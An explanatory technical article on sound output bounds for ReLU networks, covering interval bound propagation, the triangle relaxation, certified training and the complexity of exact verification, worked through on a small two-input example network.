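# Linear relaxations of ReLU networks: how sound output bounds are computed and where fixed input bounds fall short

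## What a verifier must prove about a ReLU network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish how a trained network behaves. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a limit on the output, and tries to prove that no input in the set produces an output past the limit. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier cannot run the network on each one and must derive the proof from the network's structure. Researchers have applied verifiers to image classifiers, robot controllers and networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

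### The network and the question

A feedforward ReLU network alternates affine layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs). An affine layer computes z = Wx + b from an input vector x, where the weight matrix W and bias vector b are fixed after training. Each entry of z is the pre-activation of one neuron. The ReLU computes the neuron's activation, a = max(z, 0), by leaving a positive pre-activation unchanged and replacing a negative one with zero. The activations are the input to the next affine layer. The last affine layer has no ReLU after it, and its entries are the network's outputs.

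The input set is most often a box. Around a grey-scale image, every pixel may move up or down by at most a small amount ε, independently of the others. A classifier with ten labels outputs one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. "Every slightly changed image keeps its label" then means that the original label's score stays above each of the nine other scores throughout the box. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, require that the minimum of f_i*(x) − f_i(x) over the box be above zero, where i* is the original label, for every other label i. Each difference is a linear function of the outputs, so a verifier can build it into the network by replacing the last affine layer with a single row of weights W_i* − W_i and a bias b_i* − b_i.

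So the verifier must check nine times whether the minimum of a linear function of the outputs, over all inputs in the box, is above zero. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) show in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that this form covers much more than image robustness. A requirement that some weighted sum of outputs exceed b becomes one extra affine layer with bias −b. Requirements joined by "and" or "or" become units that take the largest of several numbers, which ReLUs can compute, since max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q). Upper limits can be checked the same way, because the maximum of a quantity is minus the minimum of its negative.

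### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the function

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1.

It has two neurons, with pre-activations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The term −x1 bypasses them. (A strictly layered network can get the same effect from a third neuron with pre-activation x1 + 1, which is never negative on this box, so its ReLU changes nothing.)

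A linear function over a box is easy to minimise. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the closed form for the minimum, which takes the lower end of an input's range where its coefficient is positive and the upper end where it is negative. Here z1 and z2 each run from −2 to 2, so either neuron may be on (positive pre-activation) or off. The network is linear in each of the four on/off combinations.

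| z1 | z2 | Where this happens | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − x1 = x1 |
| on | off | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | (x1 + x2) − x1 = x2 |
| off | on | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | (x1 − x2) − x1 = −x2 |
| off | off | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | −x1 |

Every row gives f(x) = max(|x1|, |x2|), whose graph is an inverted square pyramid. The function is 0 at the origin and 1 on the whole boundary of the box, so its true range is [0, 1]. If a method computes a lower bound below 0 or an upper bound above 1, the difference from the true range is slack that the method introduced.

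In this small example, f is the larger of two numbers wherever both inputs are positive. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a theorem of Baader and colleagues that no relaxation that treats ReLUs one at a time gives exact bounds for any ReLU network computing this maximum.

### What each answer has to show

A verifier can report that a property holds, that some input violates it, or that the matter is undecided. A single counterexample is enough to show a violation, and anyone can check it by running the network, whereas a report that the property holds is a claim about every point in the set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the annual verification competition, which reflect this difference. If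 two tools contradict each other, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. Each instance consists of a network (such as a classifier of handwritten digits), a specification (such as one image and one ε) and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, an undecided one earns nothing, and a wrong one loses 150.

That penalty is for unsoundness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can prove or disprove every property given enough time. Methods that search for counterexamples can show that some properties are false, but they can never prove a property true, however long they run without finding a counterexample.

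Most fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they over-approximate. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on the box, along with some it cannot. The minimum over this larger set is never above the true minimum, so if it is positive, the true minimum is also positive and the property holds. If it is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, since the point where it occurs may not correspond to any input.

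Suppose the property is f(x) > −1/2 for the small network. The minimum of f is 0, so the property is true, but a method that returns −1 as its lower bound can neither prove nor refute it. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this outcome as a "don't know" state. In general, a verifier in this state can run the real network on the input where the relaxed minimum occurs. Occasionally the network's output there violates the property, which refutes it. How often a sound verifier ends in a "don't know" state depends on tightness, the distance between the computed bound and the true one.

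### Why exact answers are expensive

The four-row table is a complete verification method. Once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, each row becomes a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and can be solved quickly. But the number of rows can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Let [l, u] be a neuron's input range, two constants that enclose its pre-activation. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the neuron is stable and behaves as a linear function over the whole input set. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is unstable and doubles the number of cases, so n unstable neurons can require 2^n linear programs.

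Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Reluplex* when verifying prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of cases. Their solver, also called Reluplex, extends the standard simplex algorithm for linear programs and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. One property caps the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. On this property, the solver succeeded for 41 of 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 successes took about 110 hours of computing in total and 1.5 million splits. The depth of nested splits stayed far below 300, so most of the 2^300 cases never came up. In a separate comparison on eight properties, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three quickly and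 timed out on five. According to its logs, the five that timed out were the ones that needed case splits.

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential growth. Katz and colleagues argued that finding a violation is NP-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem. Their argument encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of the form "p or q or r" is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise. These expressions can sum to the number of clauses exactly when some choice of values makes every clause true.

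The published proof contained an error, though. Network inputs are real numbers, and if every variable equals 1/2, every clause scores 1, even in a formula that no true/false choice satisfies. To exclude such values, the proof adds the quantity ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each variable x, with ε tiny, and requires it to lie between 0 and ε. But the quantity is 0 at x = 1/2, so that value is still allowed. Requiring the quantity to equal ε would fix this, because between 0 and 1 only the two endpoints give that value. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

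Their repair of the other half shows that the difficulty lies in finding the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Once that pattern is known, a single linear program can confirm that a violation exists, so the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. Proving that a property holds for all inputs is the complement of finding a violation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) accordingly lists the verification of output intervals for ReLU networks as co-NP-complete.

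A verifier may have fewer cases to check because many on/off patterns never occur. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), a network with d inputs, ℓ affine layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has a number of linear pieces that grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). For the small network, that expression is 2² = 4, and all four pieces exist. The bound is useful for a controller with a handful of inputs, but not for an image with hundreds of pixels. Froese and colleagues also prove that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

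*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that even after random noise is added to every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. There is therefore no general guarantee that hard instances depend on perfectly aligned weights and would disappear with a little noise. These theorems all concern the worst case. Soltanalian states that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the ACAS Xu runs suggest that many useful properties are much easier to verify than the worst case.

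### Where linear constraints lose precision

A verifier that cannot afford all the cases can put the whole network into a single LP, provided that it enlarges the set of permitted values to one that linear constraints can describe. This enlargement is a relaxation. Affine layers need none. With constant weights, z = Wx + b is itself a linear equality, and as Mao and colleagues note, nearly all relaxation methods keep it as it stands, with no loss of precision. (The equality stops being linear if the weights are unknowns too, as in the network-editing problem of Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*.)

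Linear constraints cannot describe a ReLU exactly. The pairs (z, a) with a = max(z, 0) form the ReLU's graph, a line with a bend at the origin. The points that satisfy a set of linear constraints always form a convex set, which contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The graph is not convex, because (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on it but their midpoint (0, 1/2) does not. An LP that includes the whole graph must therefore also include points off it. The tightest possible convex relaxation of a single ReLU is the convex hull of its graph, the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

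The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph, and the hypograph is the set of points on or below it. A function is convex when its epigraph is a convex set, and concave when its hypograph is. Two linear inequalities, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, describe the ReLU's epigraph exactly, so the ReLU is convex. The same two points and midpoint as before show that its hypograph is not a convex set, so the ReLU is not concave.

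The envelope is the matching notion for functions. Over a range [l, u], the convex envelope of a function is the greatest convex function nowhere above it, and the concave envelope is the smallest concave function nowhere below it. Salman and colleagues use this pair to define the best possible relaxation of a single activation function. The ReLU is convex, so it is its own convex envelope. For an unstable neuron, the ReLU's concave envelope is the chord, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

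The lower side of this relaxation holds for every z and does not use l and u. The upper side needs them because no concave function stays above the ReLU on the entire number line. The slope of a concave function never increases from left to right, so if the function rises anywhere, it rises at least as steeply everywhere to the left and eventually drops below 0 there. A concave function above the ReLU everywhere could therefore never rise, but it would have to rise to stay above a = z on the right. So the upper bound has to be built from l and u, which are computed beforehand. As Tao and Thakur point out, it is sound only within those constants, and loose constants make it loose.

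A method can also lose precision before any ReLU is applied, if it keeps only the range of each neuron and drops the equalities that relate the neurons. In the small network, z1 and z2 both range over [−2, 2], and their sum is 2·x1, which never exceeds 2. An LP that contains both equalities enforces this limit. The two ranges alone allow z1 = z2 = 2, a sum of 4, which would require x1 = 2, outside the box.

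## Interval arithmetic: one constant range per neuron

Of the common ways to compute the constants l and u for the upper bound on an unstable ReLU, interval arithmetic takes the least computation. It goes through the network one layer at a time and keeps two numbers per neuron, the ends of its range. At the last layer these numbers bound the output, so the method can also verify a network on its own, without a linear program. In the neural network literature it is usually called interval bound propagation (IBP).

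### The rule

When every input to an affine layer has a known range, each end of z is the minimum or maximum of a linear function over a box, so the sign of each weight decides which end of that input's range to use. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, writes this by splitting the weights by sign. With W⁺ = max(W, 0) and W⁻ = min(W, 0), entry by entry, and inputs in [l, u],

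lower end of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper end of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so interval arithmetic bounds its output by clipping both ends of the input range at zero. A pre-activation in [l, u] gives an activation in [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

In the running example, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], so both activations lie in [0, 2]. For the output a1 + a2 − x1, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The true range is [0, 1].

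The ranges of z1, z2 and the two activations are all exact, and precision is lost only when the last layer adds the ranges. An output of 5 would require x1 = −1 and z1 = z2 = 2, but no input in the box makes z1 and z2 both equal 2. The rule tracks how large each term can get but not which input makes it that large. Knowing the exact range of a1 + a2, [0, 2], would only improve the result to [−1, 3], because the rule would still treat the sum and x1 as unrelated.

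Unlike the other relaxations that Mao and colleagues compare, IBP does not keep affine layers exact, so its bounds can be loose even when every neuron is stable. For example, when x1 is in [0.6, 0.8] and x2 is in [−0.1, 0.1], both neurons are on, so the network computes x1 and its true output range is [0.6, 0.8]. IBP gives [0.5, 0.9] for both z1 and z2, and [0.2, 1.2] for the output, which is five times as wide as the true range. Methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN, which keep each neuron's linear dependence on the inputs, are exact here.

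### Cost and growth with depth

The same rule can be written more briefly with centres and radii. An affine layer turns a box with centre c and radius r into one with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix products per layer, while running the network on a single input takes one, so computing the bounds takes about as long as two forward passes. For κ layers of at most n neurons, *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) gives the number of steps, up to a constant factor, as n²κ for a forward pass and n³κ² for CROWN.

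The radius form also explains the factor of five. In the small box, x1 reaches the output along three paths with weights 1, 1 and −1, and x2 along two paths with weights 1 and −1. The true effect of each input is the sum of its path weights, which is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values instead, which gives 3 and 2. With a radius of 0.1 for each input, it computes an output radius of 0.5, while the true radius is 0.1.

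Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure tightness by the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius, which here is 1/5. For networks without ReLUs, they prove that the true radius comes from multiplying all the weight matrices and then taking absolute values, while the interval radius comes from taking absolute values before multiplying. With random Gaussian weights, two layers and a hidden width of d, the ratio of expected radii is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for d = 500. Each further pair of layers multiplies their upper limit on the ratio by the same factor. For six layers of width 500, the limit is 0.056³, so interval bounds are more than 5,000 times too wide. For wide two-layer ReLU networks, the ratio is about √2 times larger than without ReLUs.

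Pruning helps narrow the pre-activation ranges because each weight set to zero drops out of |W|. *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) reports this narrowing in tests on more than 1,000 trained networks and finds that the effect compounds with depth.

### What intervals can and cannot bound exactly

Two networks can compute the same function and still have different interval bounds. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with a function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 after that. It can be written as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) or as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for the first formula and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second, because the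 outer ReLU cuts off the impossible negative values.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev prove that this kind of rewriting can always succeed up to a small error. For every continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true range on every box in the set. Their construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds a subnetwork for each, with its output clipped to stay within the slice. The intervals may still lose every dependence inside a subnetwork, but the error this causes is at most the slice's height, and at most four slices can contribute to the total error.

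Clipping f to [0, 1] illustrates the idea. On the running example's box, f already lies in [0, 1], so 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(f)) computes the same function, but the two extra ReLUs tighten the interval bounds from [−1, 5] to the exact [0, 1]. If both inputs lie in [−0.1, 0.1], the true range is [0, 0.1] but the clipped network still gives [0, 0.5], which is why the slices must be thin. The theorem provides no training method and leaves open how large the network has to be.

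The error δ cannot always shrink to zero. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where a network's output should be negative, positive and negative. The points are 2 apart, so an ideal network keeps the correct sign within every radius below 1 of each point. By continuity, its output must be 0 at −1 and 1. They prove that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points on the line, the IBP output bound for some interval strictly between them contains that value. So on some interval inside (−1, 1), the ideal network is positive but IBP cannot prove it.

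For example, a network can compute 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for which interval arithmetic on [−r, r] gives the range [1 − 2r, 1]. This range no longer proves that the function is positive once r reaches 1/2, although the function is positive on [−r, r] for every r below 1. The two theorems are compatible because a larger network can raise the provable radius to 0.99, but no network can cover every radius below 1.

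With one hidden layer the limit is stricter, and it applies even when there are gaps between the regions. Suppose points spaced 2 apart have alternating labels, and the classifier must give the correct label everywhere within a radius α ≤ 1 of each point. Mirman, Baader and Vechev show that no one-hidden-layer network lets interval arithmetic prove this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points for α = 1/2. Robust one-hidden-layer classifiers exist for any number of points, so the limit comes from interval arithmetic.

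Some of these limits are specific to intervals. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) shows that every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable can be encoded by a ReLU network for which IBP is exact, but some convex ones cannot. DeepPoly's linear bounds can be made exact for the convex functions too, given a suitable network.

### Training networks to suit the bounds

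Ordinary training changes the weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network scores labelled examples. Certified training computes the loss from the worst scores that the bounds allow in a box around each example. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that this works surprisingly well with IBP. The bounds are weak for most networks, but training adapts the network until they become tight if a suitable schedule gradually enlarges the boxes and shifts emphasis from the ordinary loss to the certified one.

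Training a network for tight interval bounds lowers its accuracy. For a two-layer network without ReLUs, Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that intervals are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. The running example breaks this condition for both inputs. Their experiments used a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 2/255. Training on adversarial examples, inputs that an attack has found to raise the loss, gave 81.2% accuracy and a tightness of 0.001. IBP training raised tightness to 0.80 but gave only 63.0% accuracy, with 51.3% of images proved robust. SABR, which propagates smaller boxes placed around adversarial examples, reached 75.6% accuracy and proved 57.7% of images robust at a tightness of only 0.18. Networks can therefore be proved robust without nearly exact interval bounds, provided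 that a stronger verifier does the final proof.

A tighter relaxation might seem an obvious improvement for training. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested this with five relaxations on four image datasets, using the same relaxation to train and to certify. They measured tightness separately on one ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified images against ε. These are their results for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3:

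| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified after training | Loss has jumps | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | no | no |
| hBox (exact affine layers, interval ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP (R) (interval ranges inside, CROWN at the output) | 2.15 | 75.4% | yes | yes |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines per ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | yes | yes |

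IBP was best in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP (R) was ahead by 41.1% to 40.4%.

The comparison with hBox shows that the problem is in the optimisation. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it would certify at least 86.8% of the images on the network that IBP training found. Training with hBox instead ended at a network on which hBox certifies fewer images.

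Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. Consider ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1], where w is the only trainable parameter. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either a ≥ 0 or a ≥ z, depending on which of −l and u is larger. For w between −1 and 0, it uses a ≥ 0, and the output's lower bound is 1. Just above w = 0, it switches to a ≥ z, and the bound drops to about 0. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, which doesn't reflect this jump. The interval bound is 1 on both sides of w = 0.

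The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, interval bounds remain piecewise linear in δ. CROWN and DeepZ use the slope of the chord, u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both change with δ, and these ratios compound from layer to layer. For four ReLU layers of 100 neurons, the worst-case formula allows polynomials of degree 5.4 billion. Changes that improved one property tended to worsen another. For example, fixing CROWN's lower line at a ≥ z removes the switch but creates a new jump where a neuron becomes inactive for its whole input range. None of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

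This evidence is a correlation across a handful of relaxations. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested the explanation more directly by smoothing the loss, replacing its value at each setting of the weights with its average over small Gaussian perturbations of those weights. They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable under mild conditions. One of their two algorithms estimates the slope of the average from loss values at pairs of opposite perturbations, which requires no gradients but is slow. The other averages ordinary gradients at perturbed weights. It is up to 40 times faster, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right slope where the loss jumps.

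With the slow training algorithm, networks trained with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, had higher certified shares than those trained with IBP in all four settings. A complete verifier did the final check on all the networks, whichever relaxation they were trained with. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the certified share was 91.5% for DeepPoly and 87.0% for IBP. Part of that gap exists because the slow algorithm made IBP worse. IBP with ordinary gradients reached 91.2%, only 0.3 points below DeepPoly, and it still did better than DeepPoly at the larger radii, with 25.7% against 22.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

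The faster algorithm made it possible to train larger networks. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, smoothed DeepPoly certified 54.9% of images, against 45.4% for IBP and 53.8% for MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with a loss on adversarial examples. But DeepPoly without smoothing also beat IBP there, with 53.2%, so the paradox does not hold for every network and radius. MTL-IBP certified 63.2% on a seven-layer network with 17 million parameters, where training with DeepPoly took too much computation. The smoothing results support the explanation at small radii, but smoothing has not replaced intervals in practice.

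In 2026 the leading methods still used IBP. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, with 300 trials for each method on each benchmark, and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each of the four methods achieved some of the best trade-offs, and the gains since the original IBP were marginal. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead. They also found that the common practice of tuning on the test set had inflated earlier results, since tuning on separate validation images gave strictly worse trade-offs.

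Fingerhut and colleagues change the architecture instead. Their network is the difference of two parts with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations. All network paths within a part have the same sign, so intervals are exact there, and only the final subtraction loses precision. Training also penalises the width of the output range. On small regression and control problems, this brought the width to within 0.5% of the minimum possible for such a difference. That minimum is the largest total rise and fall of the function along any path through the input space on which no input decreases. For the running example it is 2, since f falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1 between (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Even an ideal network of this kind would therefore give a range twice as wide as the true one.

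## The triangle relaxation: the tightest linear constraints on one ReLU

Interval arithmetic discards information about how the neurons in a layer depend on shared inputs and how each activation depends on its own pre-activation. A linear program can keep the first dependence in full because affine layers are already linear equalities. The triangle relaxation keeps as much of the second as linear constraints on a single neuron can, by replacing the graph of an unstable ReLU with its convex hull, which is a triangle. Stable neurons are already linear and need no relaxation.

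### The three inequalities

For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], where l < 0 < u, the constraints are

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The inequalities a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z describe the ReLU's epigraph and hold for every z. The last inequality keeps a on or below the chord, which has slope u/(u − l). It requires l and u to be finite.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed these constraints for verifying networks, but later papers often cite Wong and Kolter (2018) for them. They are also commonly called the Δ-relaxation, as in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020).

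To prove that the inequalities give exactly the convex hull, we write a point (z, a) as a weighted sum of the corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), with weights that add up to 1. Only (u, u) has a nonzero second coordinate, so its weight must be a/u. It also contributes a to the first coordinate. The remaining z − a must come from (l, 0), whose weight is therefore (a − z)/|l|. The weight of (0, 0) is the remainder, 1 − a/u − (a − z)/|l|.

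The point lies in the triangle exactly when no weight is negative. The weight of (u, u) is non-negative when a ≥ 0, and the weight of (l, 0) is non-negative when a ≥ z. Requiring the weight of (0, 0) to be non-negative, multiplying by |l|u and rearranging gives the chord inequality, a(u − l) ≤ u(z − l). Each constraint therefore corresponds to one corner, and together they describe exactly the triangle.

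All three corners of the triangle lie on the ReLU's graph, so every convex set that contains the graph also contains the triangle. The triangle itself contains the graph, which consists of its two lower edges, so it is the smallest such set. Any further linear constraint on z and a alone would either change nothing or exclude a point of the graph.

The triangle also appears inside exact solvers. A mixed-integer program, which restricts some variables to whole values, can encode a ReLU exactly with a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. It replaces the chord with the constraints a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1. The constraints then require δ to be at least a/u and at most (z − l − a)/|l|, and a suitable δ exists exactly when (z, a) satisfies the chord inequality. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*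 (2025) proves this equivalence directly and describes it as folklore. Loose ranges therefore slow down exact solvers too, because, as Lastruccio and colleagues explain, they weaken the relaxation that the solver uses to rule out cases.

### How the triangle grows with the range

The chord is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l) = |l|u/(|l| + u). This is at most the smaller of |l| and u, and at least half of it. A neuron that is on or off over almost all of its range therefore has a small gap, even if the range is wide. The ReLU's graph has no area, so the excess area is that of the whole triangle, |l|u/2, since its base is |l| and its height is u.

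| Input range | Height of the chord | Gap at z = 0 | Excess area |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | (z + 2)/2 | 1 | 2 |
| [−18, 2] | (z + 18)/10 | 1.8 | 18 |
| [−2, 18] | 0.9(z + 2) | 1.8 | 18 |
| [−18, 18] | (z + 18)/2 | 9 | 162 |

Widening one side from 2 to 18 less than doubles the gap, while widening both sides multiplies it by nine. As l goes to −∞ with u fixed, the chord flattens towards the constant u, and the constraint becomes a ≤ u. The LP still bounds the activation from above, but that bound no longer depends on z. As u goes to +∞ with l fixed, the slope approaches 1 and the constraint becomes a ≤ z − l. In both cases the gap at zero stays finite, but the triangle's area grows without bound. If both ends are infinite, no linear upper bound exists, because no concave function stays above the ReLU on the whole real line.

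The limit a ≤ z − l also follows from a constraint that Ehlers gives for max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, because a ReLU outputs the maximum of z and 0. Ehlers's constraint uses only the inputs' lower bounds. Ehlers describes the max-pooling constraints as the tightest linear ones possible, which is right if the upper bounds are unknown. With two inputs in [0, 1], however, they allow an output of 2, although the true maximum is 1. Salman and colleagues point out that the constraints are not optimal when both bounds on each input are known.

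Narrowing the input range until l = 0 or u = 0 removes the relaxation error. If l = 0, the chord inequality becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z. If u = 0, it becomes a ≤ 0, which together with a ≥ 0 gives a = 0. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) use this in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* to show that the LP is exact for a network with one hidden layer once the sign of every pre-activation is known.

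The triangle needs two lower constraints, and faster methods keep only one. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) derives the smallest area between the chord and a single lower line through the origin. The best line is a = z if u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise. The area is then (u − l)/2 times the smaller of |l| and u. For [−2, 2] this is 4, twice the triangle's area. When one of |l| and u is much larger than the other, the two areas are almost equal.

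### The linear program for a whole network

Ehlers combined the constraints for all neurons into one LP with a variable for every input, pre-activation and activation. Its constraints are the input box, an equality z = Wx + b for each affine layer, three inequalities for each unstable ReLU and one equality for each stable ReLU. The solver minimises the output to get a lower bound and maximises it to get an upper bound. Every run of the network on an input in the box satisfies all the constraints, so both bounds are sound.

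In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1, both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. The LP minimises or maximises a1 + a2 − x1 subject to

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1]

a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1 and a1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2

a2 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ z2 and a2 ≤ (z2 + 2)/2.

For the lower bound, averaging a1 ≥ 0 and a1 ≥ z1 gives a1 ≥ z1/2, and likewise a2 ≥ z2/2. Adding these gives a1 + a2 ≥ (z1 + z2)/2 = x1, so the output is at least 0. The LP reaches 0 at the origin with both activations at zero, so its lower bound of 0 is exact.

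The LP's lower bound is exact here because both activations have positive weights in the output, so minimising the output pushes each activation down onto the ReLU's graph, where the relaxation has no error. The same holds for any network with one hidden layer and non-negative output weights, for any sound ranges.

To maximise the output, the LP sets the activations to their upper limits, the chords, instead. Adding the two chord inequalities gives a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, so the output is at most 2. The LP can reach 2 at every point of the box. At the origin, for example, it sets both activations to 1, although the true activations are both 0. The LP's range is therefore [0, 2], compared with [−1, 5] from interval arithmetic and a true range of [0, 1].

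The ranges [−2, 2] are exact, so they do not cause the error at the upper end. Salman and colleagues prove that the triangles of all neurons in a layer together describe the convex hull of the layer's graph if the pre-activations fill a box. In the running example, the pairs (z1, z2) that the network can produce fill only the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. In terms of the pre-activations, f equals (|z1| + |z2|)/2, which is at most 1 on the diamond but reaches 2 at the corners of the square. The LP's equalities rule out those corners, but each chord still spans the full range [−2, 2], so the LP's upper bound is still 2.

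Anderson and colleagues bound the LP's error when it maximises a weighted sum of the activations in a network with one hidden layer. If the LP and the real network reach their maxima at the same input, the error is at most the sum, over neurons with positive output weights, of the weight times the neuron's gap at zero. If the two inputs differ, the bound grows with the distance between them. In the running example, both maxima occur at (1, 1), so the bound is 1 + 1 = 2. The actual error is only 1, all from the second neuron, which has its full gap at z2 = 0. The first neuron adds no error because z1 = 2 is the end of its range, where the chord meets the ReLU.

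Rewriting the network can sometimes remove this error. The two extra ReLUs that clip f to [0, 1] also make the LP exact on this box. However, the theorem of Baader and colleagues on the maximum of two inputs shows that no rewriting can make it exact on every smaller box.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

A chord is not an upper bound on the ReLU outside the input range it was built for. For example, the chord for [−2, 2] has height 2.5 at z = 3, where the ReLU equals 3. The effect in an LP is worse than one wrong activation because the triangle has no points with z below l or above u, so the LP silently excludes every input that takes a neuron outside its assumed range.

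Suppose a faulty computation gives [−1/2, 1/2] for both neurons of the running example. The chords become (z + 1/2)/2, and the LP's upper bound falls to 1/2. A verifier would then wrongly certify that f stays below 3/4, although f(1, 0) = 1. The inequalities a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z hold whatever the bounds on z are, which is why Tao and Thakur's method for editing networks can use them to bound outputs from above while the weights change.

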